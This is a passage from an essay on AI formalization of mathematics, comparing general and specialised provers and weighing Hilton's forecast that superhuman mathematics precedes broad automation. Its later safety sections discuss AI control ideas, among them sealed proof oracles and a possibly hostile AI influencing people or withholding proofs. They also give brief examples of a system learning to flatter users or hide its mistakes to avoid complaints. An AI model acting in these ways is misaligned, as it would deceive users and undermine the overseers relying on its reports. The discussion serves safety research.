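Most of the improvement came from the ordinary-language proofs, which another general model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote. One copy wrote a proof and a second looked for errors, and they repeated this until the proof passed three separate checks. Claude then translated the proof into Lean. Even on problems that arrive as formal statements, the agent did much better when a general model had first worked out the proof in English. A system that knew only formal proofs could not have used those English proofs.

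The last problem, A5, required a different fix. Claude kept getting stuck on one lemma, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the conversation had become too long for it to work well. They gave the lemma to a fresh agent with a hint from GPT-5.2, and that worked. Numina-Lean-Agent took 34 hours on the problem, compared with under nine for AxiomProver, though it ran every step sequentially.

The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for A5, or about $1,800 in total. Twelve problems are too few to rank the systems. Aristotle solved 10 of them, and a system with a true success rate of 83% would still solve all twelve about 11% of the time.

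Liu and colleagues also tried the agent on research mathematics. A mathematician, a Lean expert and the agent formalized a November 2025 preprint on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities in under two weeks of part-time work, producing more than 8,000 lines. When the agent found that a formal statement was false, it sometimes corrected the statement, whereas provers that only receive a statement can at best try to prove it and its negation. Letting the agent change statements is useful but risky, because the formalization can end up no longer matching the paper.

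SorryDB compares general models and specialised provers on proof gaps from 78 Lean projects. With 32 attempts per gap and no error messages, Gemini Pro 3 filled 20.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 filled 15.4%, and the provers Goedel and Kimina filled 11.3% and 7.7%. Lean's built-in tactics, which involve no language model, filled 8.4%. The provers did relatively better on competition problems than on the rest.

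This poor result for specialisation comes from an unfair comparison. Kimina has 8 billion parameters and Goedel 32 billion, and the leading general models are probably far larger. Both provers were trained on older versions of Lean, and on whole theorems rather than gaps in the middle of someone else's proof. Goedel still beat Qwen 3, an openly available general model, which filled 8.1% of the gaps. SorryDB is good evidence that training on competition problems carries over poorly to real projects, but we can infer little from it about what a much larger prover could do.

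### What formal training adds

Specialised systems were ahead at finding proofs in 2024, when AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad. Yang and colleagues write that many earlier attempts to use language models on such problems had failed. The specialised systems' lead lasted about a year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary language.

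For proofs in Lean, the specialised systems stayed ahead a little longer. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all twelve Putnam problems in December 2025, eight of them within the exam time. Numina-Lean-Agent matched the score within weeks but took longer to solve the problems. In January 2026, people also combined general and specialised systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to find proofs for several of the easier Erdős problems and Aristotle to formalize them.

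The best current argument for specialisation is lower cost. Leanstral 1.5 is cheap to run because it activates only about 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token. FLTEval, one of its tests, is drawn from real contributions to Buzzard's Fermat project and requires models to define new concepts as well as complete proofs. i-SCOOP reports that Leanstral scored 43.2 with eight attempts per task, above Claude Opus 4.6's 39.6, at a seventh of the cost. According to Mistral AI, the first version of Leanstral had already beaten general open models several times its size.

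Leanstral also solves more problems when it can work for longer. On PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems, it solved 44 with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt, 493 with a million and 587 with four million. Formal training therefore seems useful for proving thousands of well-defined lemmas, which is a large part of any big formalization.

According to the ZenML summary, Axiom makes the broader claim that its formal approach beat informal systems on the Putnam with orders of magnitude less data. This comparison appears to leave out all the text that Axiom's base models were trained on before the company got them. The summary also suggests that Axiom knows how much this earlier training matters. It compares reinforcement learning on a weak base model to training an untalented person, who would still end up worse than a self-taught genius like Ramanujan.

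A specialized prover can depend on general models both in how it is trained and in how it is used. *AIProver* (2026) describes a prover made by fine-tuning Leanstral, which Mistral AI had made from its general Small 4 family. A general coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, can call AIProver as a tool, using a file of instructions on what to delegate, how to judge the Lean code that comes back and when to split a problem up.

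Even AlphaProof, the most specialised system in the table, relied partly on language models. Yang and colleagues attribute its Olympiad result to combining reinforcement learning with autoformalization, which translates problems from ordinary language into formal ones for the system to practise on.

### Sufficient, necessary or cheapest?

People who say that formalization depends on general models could mean that these models are sufficient for it, that no narrower system could do it, or only that general models were the cheapest way to do it.

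There is strong evidence that general models are sufficient. The best examples are Fermat's Last Theorem and Armstrong's papers, and the Putnam and Erdős results also support this conclusion. The models do need a good harness, since Anthropic's attempts at Fermat failed until the team switched to Prove2Me. They may also have been trained in Lean. Liu and colleagues gave Claude no training in formal proof, but Anthropic may well have done so, because a proof checker gives any AI company a cheap source of reliable feedback. None of these results shows how well a general model would formalize if its training had included nothing from proof assistants.

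Whether general models are necessary depends on what counts as general. Training a system on formal proofs alone is not enough, because papers are written partly in ordinary language. But a model trained only on Lean, programming, and every mathematics paper, textbook and forum would not be general. Nobody seems to have built such a model at anything like the scale of the leading models. Yang and colleagues note that even mathematical language models usually start as general or coding models and are then trained on more mathematics.

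Axiom and Mistral AI built on general models when they could have started from scratch, which is good evidence that general models were the cheapest route for them. It doesn't show that general models are necessary, because a general model's other customers pay for most of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and mathematics brings in 1% of its revenue, so that $10 million of the cost falls on mathematics. A mathematics-only model that did the same job for $100 million would be far cheaper to build, but it would cost mathematicians ten times as much. Companies would therefore choose the general model even if a narrower one would work.

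An experiment could. Train a series of general models and a series of mathematics-only models with the same methods and the same budgets, then give both the same practice in Lean and the same harness. Draw papers at random from those published after training, have each model formalize them, and have experts compare the statements. The mathematics-only models should also take tests in other subjects, to confirm that they really are narrow. The share of papers formalized might look like one of these invented cases:

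| Training budget | General model | Mathematics-only, if general was just cheaper | Mathematics-only, if general was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| $100 million | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| $1 billion | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| $10 billion | 95% | 85% | 15% |

The narrow model would get the same results for ten times the money if the general model was just cheaper, but would stop improving if the general model was necessary. Results at the smallest budget would be the same in both cases, so a small experiment would not settle the question. A plateau wouldn't quite prove that the general model was necessary, since a better training method might get the narrow one past it.

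The evidence so far supports the view that general models are enough for routine formalization, but it doesn't settle whether they are necessary. It is also consistent with their having been only the cheapest option. A mathematics-only model seems more likely to keep costing more than a general one than to stop improving before it can formalize research routinely. It would have most of the skills it needs, since reading papers, filling gaps and choosing definitions draw on mathematics, and debugging and searching draw on programming. Coordination is the most likely exception. Agents that plan, delegate and review one another's work may be using what general models learned from software projects and offices. The failures of the first Fermat attempts and of single agents on research papers suggest that long formalizations often fail at coordination.

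## Did routine formalization come before broad automation?

"Broadly capable AI" can mean either a general model, which can attempt many kinds of task, from writing emails to writing Lean, or broad automation, in which AI does most of the work that people now do across the economy. Routine formalization arrived well after the first general models. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 442* that general models were already taking over from specialised mathematics models by January 2026.

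Broad automation had not happened by December 2026, so in that sense formalization came first. Whether its lead lasts months or years depends on why mathematics was easier to automate than other work, which people were already debating in 2025.

### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, a former set theorist who works at the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025) in the second half of 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that AI might be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics for several years while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. He called superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years (about 2029 to 2033), and thought world GDP might still be growing by less than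 10% a year when it arrived.

He used "vastly superhuman" to mean, roughly, that an AI given a mathematics problem would return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. This is much harder than formalizing papers, because the AI has to find the proof itself.

Hilton had three main reasons for expecting this. First, mathematics is easy to check automatically, and in other areas where that was true, such as board games and video games, researchers had needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI. Second, progress had been very fast, with AI going from struggling with grade-school problems to an Olympiad gold medal in four years. Third, he thought that only two ingredients were missing, apart from scale. One was a supply of new problems, varied enough to cover the mathematics people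 care about and finely graded in difficulty, because an AI can't become superhuman by studying a fixed set of problems that people have solved. The other was a reliable way to translate informal mathematics into formal mathematics, because without it a model in training will learn to write proofs that pass the checker without being correct.

That second ingredient is autoformalization. Hilton called it "basically a coding problem" and thought it wasn't far beyond the models of 2025, since people find formalization hard largely because it is laborious. His forecast therefore implies that good formalization comes first, then superhuman mathematics, then broad automation. Szegedy's 2020 plan had the same first two steps.

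Hilton expected other work to lag behind mathematics because most of it is hard to check. AI was much less impressive at running a small business than at mathematics. It had improved about as quickly at coding, but his impression was that most of those gains came on tasks that are easy to check. For tasks that are hard to check, companies might eventually have to collect expensive feedback from long real-world projects. Lean can check a proof in minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether a new manager was a good choice. Building the infrastructure for this could take several years, so he found a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible.

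He also extrapolated from revenue. AI companies were earning about 0.01% of world GDP. OpenAI projected tenfold growth over four years, and Hilton assumed another tenfold growth in the four years after that:

0.01% × 10 × 10 = 1% of world GDP by 2033

This is weaker evidence than his other reasons. Hilton allowed that AI companies won't capture all the value they create, but the gap between the two could be very large. If AI did work for a twentieth of what people used to charge, AI revenue of 1% of GDP would correspond to work that had once cost 20% of GDP, so AI could automate a lot of work without earning much.

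About a year later, in *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. He now thought AI would probably be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade.

It is hard to tell how close AI already is to meeting Hilton's definition. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote about ten OpenAI results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI put the cost of each result below $2,000 and published Lean code, but didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Hilton's definition covers every problem that a mathematician could solve in ten years, so a list of successes can't show that AI meets it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November can't show this either, though it does show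 that AI could help with problems far harder than most that the definition covers.

### Does mathematics need formal checking?

One commenter on Hilton's post doubted that formal translation was necessary, guessing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level by getting AI to check ordinary-language proofs more reliably. People have mostly improved at mathematics in the same way. If AI becomes good at mathematics through informal checking, the method might carry over to other informal work that is fairly easy to check, including many software tasks. The gap between mathematics and the rest of the economy would then be smaller than Hilton expected.

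OpenAI's account of its Olympiad result fits this guess. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company stresses that its model wrote natural-language proofs without tools, and that such proofs are hard to verify. Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been very good at easily verified tasks, such as problems with a single correct number. The work people want help with is less clear-cut, because an answer may be mostly right and still contain errors.

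One respondent in the discussion, apparently Hilton, agreed that formalization didn't drive the Olympiad results. But the respondent argued that training on informal proofs probably still depends on known answers or reference solutions, which nobody has for problems beyond human ability. A proof assistant can check proofs without them. AI was also already better at using proof assistants than most mathematicians, so formal checking seemed a natural next step. Hilton was not confident about this.

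The results from 2026 partly support both positions. Numina-Lean-Agent did far better on the Putnam when it had informal proofs to work from, and more than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code. Informal reasoning clearly accomplished a lot on its own. But companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell how much of that reasoning the models learned from formal proofs.

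### Could progress in mathematics close the gap?

Hilton had set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and the possibility that a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown would hold everything back. In another reply, a commenter objected that leaving out faster AI research might explain much of Hilton's conclusion. The commenter argued that an AI superhuman at everything that could be checked easily and with few resources could do a lot of coding and some small-scale research. The commenter estimated that fully automating research engineering, which would also take some skill at tasks that are harder to check, might make AI progress three times as fast.

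If everything sped up threefold, Hilton's lag of two to five years would shrink to between 8 and 20 months. But not everything would speed up, since a business plan that takes a year to succeed or fail would still take a year, however fast the researchers worked. The commenter still found Hilton's gap plausible, and agreed more strongly with a version in which AI can't yet fully automate AI research. The leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", according to a 2026 statement that Clark printed in full.

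Two other replies suggested that mathematics might affect the economy more directly. One argued from the Curry–Howard correspondence, the link between proofs and programs on which Lean relies, that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The argument works for programs with a complete formal specification. But a customer who asks for a simple booking website hasn't written one, and working out what the customer wants is the sort of task that is hard to check.

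The other reply pointed out that cheap proofs could create new kinds of work. In some industries, engineers might be able to describe a product completely in mathematics, but they build prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. Suppose each prototype takes six months and costs $50,000. If an AI could solve the equations instead, the company might try dozens of designs a day for $1,000. The commenter couldn't name such an industry, though someone else offered protein design as a comparison. Mathematics AI could therefore have large economic effects while remaining poor at office work, which would make GDP a misleading guide to how general AI had become.

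### Formalization as a sign of general intelligence

Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, agreed in their bet that success at eight of their ten tasks, one of which is formalization, would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

Hilton's argument doesn't contradict this premise, but it makes formalization one of the less informative tasks on the list. Success is evidence of generality only if an AI that wasn't general would probably have failed. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI is general, and thinks a general AI would have a 95% chance of being able to formalize arbitrary proofs. If an AI that isn't general would have only a 10% chance, success should raise the 20% to 70%. If it would have an 80% chance, success should raise it only to 23%. (All these percentages are invented.)

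The creator of the play-money market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* recalls that people once thought grandmaster-level chess would require AGI, and personally believed the same about superhuman mathematics until recently. The market is about whether, before 2030, AI will be able to solve any problem that a team of Fields medalists can, and it is void if AGI comes first. In October 2025 traders gave this a 19% chance, which suggests they thought it unlikely without AGI.

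Anthropic expected a much smaller gap. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic predicted that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, from biology to mathematics, by early 2027. Under that forecast, superhuman mathematics would arrive at about the same time as similar ability in the other sciences.

Litt also doubted that mathematics was special. In July 2025, he listed the obstacles to AI doing good research as long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many other jobs present the same obstacles. He repeated the point in early 2026, telling Epoch AI that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He wouldn't be surprised if they did high-quality mathematical research too once they could manage software projects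 of that size.

Litt and Hilton therefore disagreed about what makes work hard for AI. Litt's view implies that task length should matter most, while Hilton's implies that AI should handle a long task much better when it can check its own progress.

### The same models on other work

The most useful evidence comes from early 2026, when Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) compared AI's "time horizon" on different kinds of software work. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which AI succeeds half the time. On tasks that were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas, the paper estimated a horizon of between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on the standard tasks used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. The author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked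 at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon was shorter still, by a factor of two or three.

So an AI with a 50% chance of finishing a year-long, easily checked project would have had the same chance of finishing a typical company task that took only about a week. Task length alone can't explain such a large difference.

Redwood Research also describes giving similar AI agents several large jobs. On two software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work each. On an AI research task, they did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of work. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. The choice of task may explain part of the difference, because the research task was to improve something people had already optimized well. These figures are one person's estimates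 from a handful of projects.

The explanation fits formalization closely. If an AI can write tests and run them repeatedly, its mistakes rarely matter, because it can keep fixing the program until the tests pass. It can use Lean's kernel to check proofs in the same way. The author thought performance dropped most between tasks that AI can check for itself while working and tasks that only its trainers can check. Formal statements belong to the second group, because Lean can't check whether they match the paper, so formalization contains a smaller version of the same gap.

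Hilton was therefore right that checking was important. Litt was right that mathematics was not the only such field, because easily tested software advanced along with it. His conditional prediction also held up well. Within months of the interview, AI was doing software projects of the size he had mentioned and research mathematics he had not expected so soon.

AI may still have sped up formalization more than most software work. Cook (2026) estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI verified it in 17 hours, a ratio of nearly 8,000. Cook's estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalize as a page of a textbook. Without that assumption, the ratio is still about 390. Both ratios compare people's working hours with elapsed time, however, and many agents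 may have been running at once.

Later figures from Anthropic suggest that AI's weakness at research was already shrinking. According to an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This shows that a leading AI company trusted AI to write nearly all its code, though engineers still directed and reviewed the work. Code is also among the easiest kinds of work to check, so the figure is weak evidence about fields such as management or law.

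In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is more relevant to the dispute, because research requires choosing what to try. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. But if the rise is roughly right, the work that Redwood Research's author found hardest to automate in March had changed a lot by August.

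### Use at work and the economy

Outside the AI companies, AI was doing much less. A quarter of US businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. A Gallup survey for the third quarter found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. These surveys are a poor guide to what AI was able to do, because they count an accountant who has AI polish an email as a user but not a firm that could automate half its accounts and hasn't tried.

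The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. These figures reflect spending prompted by AI, which would have raised GDP in the same way even if the data centres had turned out to be useless. Productivity is more relevant, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If AI were already doing most people's work, the gains should be obvious. But they would also be small if AI could do much more than employers had yet used it for.

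Formalization itself shows such a delay, since most new papers still have no formal proof. Comparing what AI can do in mathematics with what it does in the rest of the economy would therefore be unfair. Formalization isn't clearly ahead of other work in actual use. The evidence that it came first is about ability, and is strongest in comparison with work that is hard to check.

### How long has the gap lasted?

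The experiences of Taylor and Armstrong suggest that formalization became routine in some fields between March and November 2026. If so, it has been ahead of broad automation for less than a year, which is too short to confirm the several years that Hilton forecast. Hilton's period also starts later, when AI becomes vastly superhuman at mathematics.

Mathematicians still described broad automation as something to come. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, told Understanding AI that AI would be "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work "very shortly" (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In September Baker (2026) expected AI to be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon" (*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*).

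Estimates of when the rest will follow are much further apart. If Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level ability by early 2027 came true, the gap in ability could close within months, although employers would need longer to change how they work. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI, which would at least double the pace of science and be capable of taking over the world, was 2038. He couldn't rule it out within nine months. On his median date, formalization would have been routine for about twelve years. (Transformative AI and broad automation aren't the same event, but it would be surprising if they were many years apart.)

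The earliest sign of the gap closing would probably be a change in time horizons. If AI could finish hard-to-check projects nearly as long as the easy-to-check ones it can finish, Hilton's main reason for expecting a lag would no longer hold. A continued rise in the share of research that AI leads would also be a sign, especially if outsiders measured it and other companies reported the same. In the wider economy, the evidence would be employers handing over whole jobs whose results take months to judge, and output per hour then rising in those jobs. More employees saying that they use AI would be much weaker evidence, because every employee could use it while people still did most of the work.

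## What does this mean for AI safety strategy?

Some people who worried about advanced AI hoped it would become very good at formal mathematics years before it became good at most other things. Such an AI could do little harm by itself, and people could use its proofs to prepare for more dangerous systems. The record so far is discouraging, since general models wrote many of the most important formal proofs and formalization has led broad automation by less than a year. But some of the planned uses did not depend on a long lead.

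The hope is an example of differential technological development. Bostrom (2002) introduced this idea in *Existential Risks*, proposing to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. People can rarely stop a useful technology permanently, but they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. In a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, Bostrom recommends promoting research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Developments that help attackers and defenders equally count as neutral.

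Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, add two conditions: someone has to foresee what a technology will do, and someone has to have the power to change when it arrives. They find that both can sometimes be met. The forecasts were supposed to meet the first condition for formal mathematics.

### Five years, or none

Let F be the date when formal mathematics matures, so that AI can cheaply formalize and prove most of what people ask it to. Let G be the date when general AI becomes dangerous. The window is

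W = G − F

If W is positive, people could use the time to verify software that a dangerous AI might attack. They could also advance the theory of alignment, making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Most ambitiously, they could build an AI they had proved safe.

In a hypothetical example, a country wants verified control software for its electricity grid. Engineers and regulators need three years to agree exactly what the software must do. AI then takes three months to write it and prove it correct, and installing it takes another year. Suppose formal mathematics matures in 2030 and the work starts then. If general AI becomes dangerous in 2035, the new software is running nine months before that. If general AI becomes dangerous in 2030 instead, the grid is exposed for 51 months.

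If the engineers start in 2027, without waiting for the AI, the software is ready 45 months early with a five-year window, and the grid is exposed for 15 months instead of 51 with no window. The proof takes three months in every case, so a faster prover would hardly help, while starting the specification early saves three years.

| Hoped-for use | Five-year window | No window |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software for critical systems | Time to specify, prove and install it | Still useful, but late unless the specifications are ready |
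| Alignment theory | Researchers can work with the results for years | AI can still prove theorems, but people have little time to apply them |
| AI with proved safety | People can try to build it before G | It has to compete with dangerous AI that already exists |
| Checking proofs from an untrusted AI | Useful | Just as useful, and more urgent |

Proof checking works even if there is no period when AI can formalize mathematics but isn't yet dangerous, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. A dangerous AI can't make a false theorem pass a sound proof-checking kernel. People can therefore use such an AI's proofs about software, provided that the kernel is sound and that they wrote the specification or read it carefully themselves.

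G also stands for more than one date. An AI could be dangerous to computer networks long before it could run a company, so the time to secure those networks would run out first.

### Code and machines with proofs attached

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, propose building much of society's technology on formal proof. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program, so nobody has to trust the programmer. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware. Chips would run only programs with such proofs, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would work only when given a proof that the action was safe.

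They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Today, stopping the group at any one stage depends on somebody noticing. Under the plan, the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety.

Producing proof-carrying code involves finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over everything except the specification, which people would write with AI's help. They were optimistic about the proofs because splitting a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If a proof is 2n symbols long and each symbol has two possible values, there are 2²ⁿ candidates, but only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ if each half can be searched for separately. For n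 = 20, that is about 2 million candidates instead of 1.1 trillion. Real proofs don't split so neatly, but the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem relied on breaking the proof into small statements.

This optimism about proofs was the most speculative part of the plan in 2023, and it has held up best. Writing the specification is now the main problem. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials. That attacker would get in even though the proof was correct and the software worked as specified.

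Proving what DNA will do in the body is much harder. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

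A commenter on Dickson's article objected that the proposals didn't require this, and that one could instead prove that a synthesizer never makes certain known pathogens. That goal is much more realistic, because the specification is little more than a list and a rule for comparing sequences. But it protects people less, since an attacker could look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The same trade-off affects most of the plan, because the properties that are easy to specify tend to be narrower than the ones people care about.

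Dickson also uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how much a proof can leave out. Engineers formally checked that its landing software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Historically, about half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of success.

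Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so by Gödel's completeness theorem, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find. This is true of the mathematical description of the computer, but a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find, and an attack may use something that the description omits. In one such attack, which they mention, someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor and eventually opens a back door, and a proof about the chip's logic alone wouldn't rule this out.

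### Turning neural networks into code

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very hard to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that most deployed verified systems will not be neural networks. Instead, people would train a network, extract the algorithm it learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small success, which he calls a toy example. An automated tool studied a network that had learned to add numbers and produced Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. He concludes from this approach that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

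Addition can be specified in one line, but nobody has a comparable specification for giving good advice or summarizing an article fairly, so it isn't clear what one would prove about code extracted from a chatbot. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He also doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still need to make those networks safe.

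Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to be at the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI study the first one's network, which might be possible before AGI.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. This evidence could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other drivers, pedestrians and the weather,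 and the specification would include traffic rules.

A formula in the paper shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and someone has proved that the AI meets the specification for n steps in the model. The probability that it does so in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but 37% over 10,000. A system that acts once a second takes more than 31 million steps a year. To keep the bound at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 3 billion. The proof can be flawless in all these cases, so a better prover would not improve the numbers.

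Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. This is a good answer when people can read the model, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a wide range of what people might do and proving safety for all of it. A wider range makes the result safer, but a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might not be able to drive at all.

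They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the dangerous AI, in a form nobody can check.

Specifications cause similar trouble. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone has to define harm. One could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as user complaints. But a system that tries hard to avoid complaints may learn to flatter people or hide its mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Goodhart's law and conclude that specifications for powerful systems may have to be very accurate.

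The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues suggests a plan for the window itself, which is to train an expert prover only on mathematics and computer science and let it do nothing except add theorems to a formal library. The prover would know little about the outside world and have no practice at influencing people, so it would have little opportunity to seek power. The training method follows a 2020 plan by Szegedy, one of the paper's co-authors. The proposal required somebody to build a strong enough narrow prover before general models could do the job, and as far as anyone knows, nobody did. People now get formal proofs largely from general models that know a great deal about the outside world.

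That loses the safety that came from the prover's ignorance, though the kernel can still check the proofs.

### An AI that only outputs proofs

Szegedy similarly sees formal reasoning by AI itself as a robust path to AI safety. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) summarizes an interview in which he contrasts language models' informal reasoning, which can contain errors or be subverted, with reasoning that a machine can check.

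An AI that had to prove its conclusions could not slip in a false step, but it could still use true conclusions for bad ends. For instance, it might correctly prove that a series of small transfers would empty a bank account without setting off any of the bank's alarms. Verified reasoning makes an AI more reliable, which is good only if people also control its goals.

The approach is more promising for software. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, says in Asterisk that he expects AI to make it possible to prove theorems about extremely complex programs, including ones that AI wrote. Amazon already uses Lean to prove safety and security properties of Cedar, the system that controls who may do what in its cloud services. Marblestone is less sure about broader uses, such as the start-up Harmonic's plans for factories, because those plans depend on how much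 of a factory anyone can describe formally.

An older thought experiment, the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, is an extreme case of checked output. People choose some theorems in advance, and a powerful AI in a sealed computer looks for proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A simple checker reports 1 for each theorem with a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and people then destroy the computer without reading the proofs. Because people see only the 1s and 0s, the AI can't persuade them of anything. At most, it can withhold proofs it has found, so with 20 theorems it can choose among no more than 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers.

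The oracle might well be safe, but it would do little to make other AI safe. It could report that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, for example, but alignment research doesn't depend on that answer. Alignment researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and by the time they can state it formally, they have often done most of the research. Letting the AI suggest theorems, or even designs for safer AI, would make it far more useful, but it would also give a possibly hostile AI a way to influence what people build.

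*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) notes that "oracle" can mean either a module that answers questions in one field or a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Today's provers are used as oracles in the first sense, though not on sealed computers. Researchers read the proofs and often let the provers choose the lemmas and write the definitions.

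Others have tried to think of better questions for such a machine. A commenter on *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* found only one item even vaguely plausible as a research plan, and pointed out that that item would require a formal definition of "helpful, harmless, and honest". One reader of Hilton's 2025 essay asked what people would do with a superhuman prover that cost $1 per question. Another had the impression from mathematicians that their main difficulty was deciding what to prove.

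Some alignment research does have precise questions. Hilton describes a contest run by his organization, the Alignment Research Center, in which entrants write programs that estimate a neural network's average output from its weights. A good program should do at least as well as running the network on many sample inputs with the same amount of computing. Many entries in the warm-up round appear to come from people using language models. If these ways of estimating output ever worked for large trained networks, they might help researchers estimate how often a model would misbehave in situations nobody had tested.

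The contest is a special case of a broader conjecture, supported so far mainly by examples, a lack of good counterexamples and philosophical argument. An AI that could prove theorems cheaply would be a real help with this conjecture. But Hilton doesn't think any of the theoretical groups has exactly the right ideas yet, and hopes a newcomer will notice something they have all missed.

### Could anyone have made the window longer?

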